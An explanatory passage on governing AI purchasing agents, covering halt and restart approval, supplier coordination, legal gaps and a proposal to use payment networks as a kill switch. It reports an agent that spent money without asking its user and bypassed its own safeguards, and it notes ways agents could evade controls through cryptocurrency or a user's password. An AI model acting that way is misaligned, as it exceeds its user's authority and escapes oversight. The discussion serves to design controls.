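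Software should be able to start a halt on its own, but a person should usually approve the restart. Members of the Bank's consortium warned that agents may leave less time for the usual escalation to a manager, so a halt that waits for approval could come too late. A restart is less urgent, particularly when buyers can still prepay. Clearing 180 false alarms a year would take 90 hours of staff time if each took half an hour. The distributor could save some of that time by letting the mildest restrictions expire after a day if the buyer's order rate has returned to normal.

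*AgentCity* requires a panel of at least five people to make such decisions, and bars anyone with a stake in the agents involved. A panel that size makes little sense for one oven order, so the distributor could let one person in finance restore a single buyer's credit. It could require two people, neither paid on commission, to end a halt on all agents. If nobody makes a decision, the buyer should stay on prepayment.

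### When one organization's halt isn't enough

An agent that loses its credit with the distributor can try another supplier a second later. If thirty suppliers each see a small burst of odd orders, the burst may be too small to reach any one supplier's threshold, even though the total would alarm all of them.

Nobody can call a joint halt. A marketplace operator can stop trading on its own platform, but independent suppliers on the open web have no such operator. Reid and colleagues describe gaps like this, which neither single organizations nor voluntary coalitions can close, as something for policymakers to assess.

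The law gives little clear protection to organizations that halt dealings with agents. A seller that delays an accepted order may breach its contract unless the terms allow the delay. Competitors that agree to stop dealing with a particular buyer may violate competition law. Business Quarter reports that even in finance, the Financial Policy Committee found in November that liability for automated transactions was still unresolved.

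Suppliers could take a smaller step by sharing facts and deciding separately what to do. One might report that agents using a certain software version began repeating orders at 2:05 p.m. Copying one another's halts automatically would be a mistake. Suppose thirty suppliers each have a 1% daily chance of a false alarm about the same group of agents. If one alarm stopped the group everywhere, the chance of a needless halt would rise from 1% to 26% a day. If it took alarms from three suppliers, the chance would fall to about 0.3%, as long as the false alarms were independent. But a holiday or a heat wave could set off several alarms at once.

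### Payment systems as a control point

Suppliers that lack a common operator may still use the same card networks and banks. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton suggests using those payment systems to control agents. An agent can run on many computers in several countries, often without a single off switch. But Denton argues that if it depends on a few large payment networks, withdrawing its access to them would act as a kill switch. Governments already use banks and card networks this way to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules.

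Most of Denton's suggestions are milder than a complete cutoff. They include registering the wallets that agents control, capping how much or how often those wallets can pay, and flagging unusual payments for review. Authorities could also prepare powers to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. All of these measures can be reversed if the fears prove exaggerated. Denton cites a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A $20 cap enforced by the payment system would have blocked that purchase, even though the agent had bypassed its own safeguards.

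Denton leaves open who would hold these powers. A central bank might control emergency measures that affect financial stability, and consumer regulators might oversee the register of wallets. Another option is a new authority for AI agents. The post gives Denton's views, not the Bank's policy.

Agents could try to avoid the controls by paying in cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most suppliers and workers still use the regulated financial system, so an agent would usually have to convert its money through an exchange that authorities can supervise. This answer is reasonable for an agent buying equipment such as ovens, but less so for one that pays other agents in cryptocurrency for computing time or stolen data. The controls could also miss an agent that logs in to a bank with its user's password.

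For the distributor, a payment block has a more basic flaw. It wouldn't stop an agent from ordering on 30-day credit, because the agent pays nothing when it orders. It might, however, stop the agent from paying for last month's ovens, which could make honest buyers late on their payments. A block also wouldn't stop an agent that copies customer records and buys nothing.

A payment halt would work better if it stopped new purchases but let principals pay existing invoices by hand. It would also need a backup in case the halt malfunctioned and stopped ordinary payments too. Breeden has raised a related idea for cyberattacks: one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a program that Ukraine launched in 2022.
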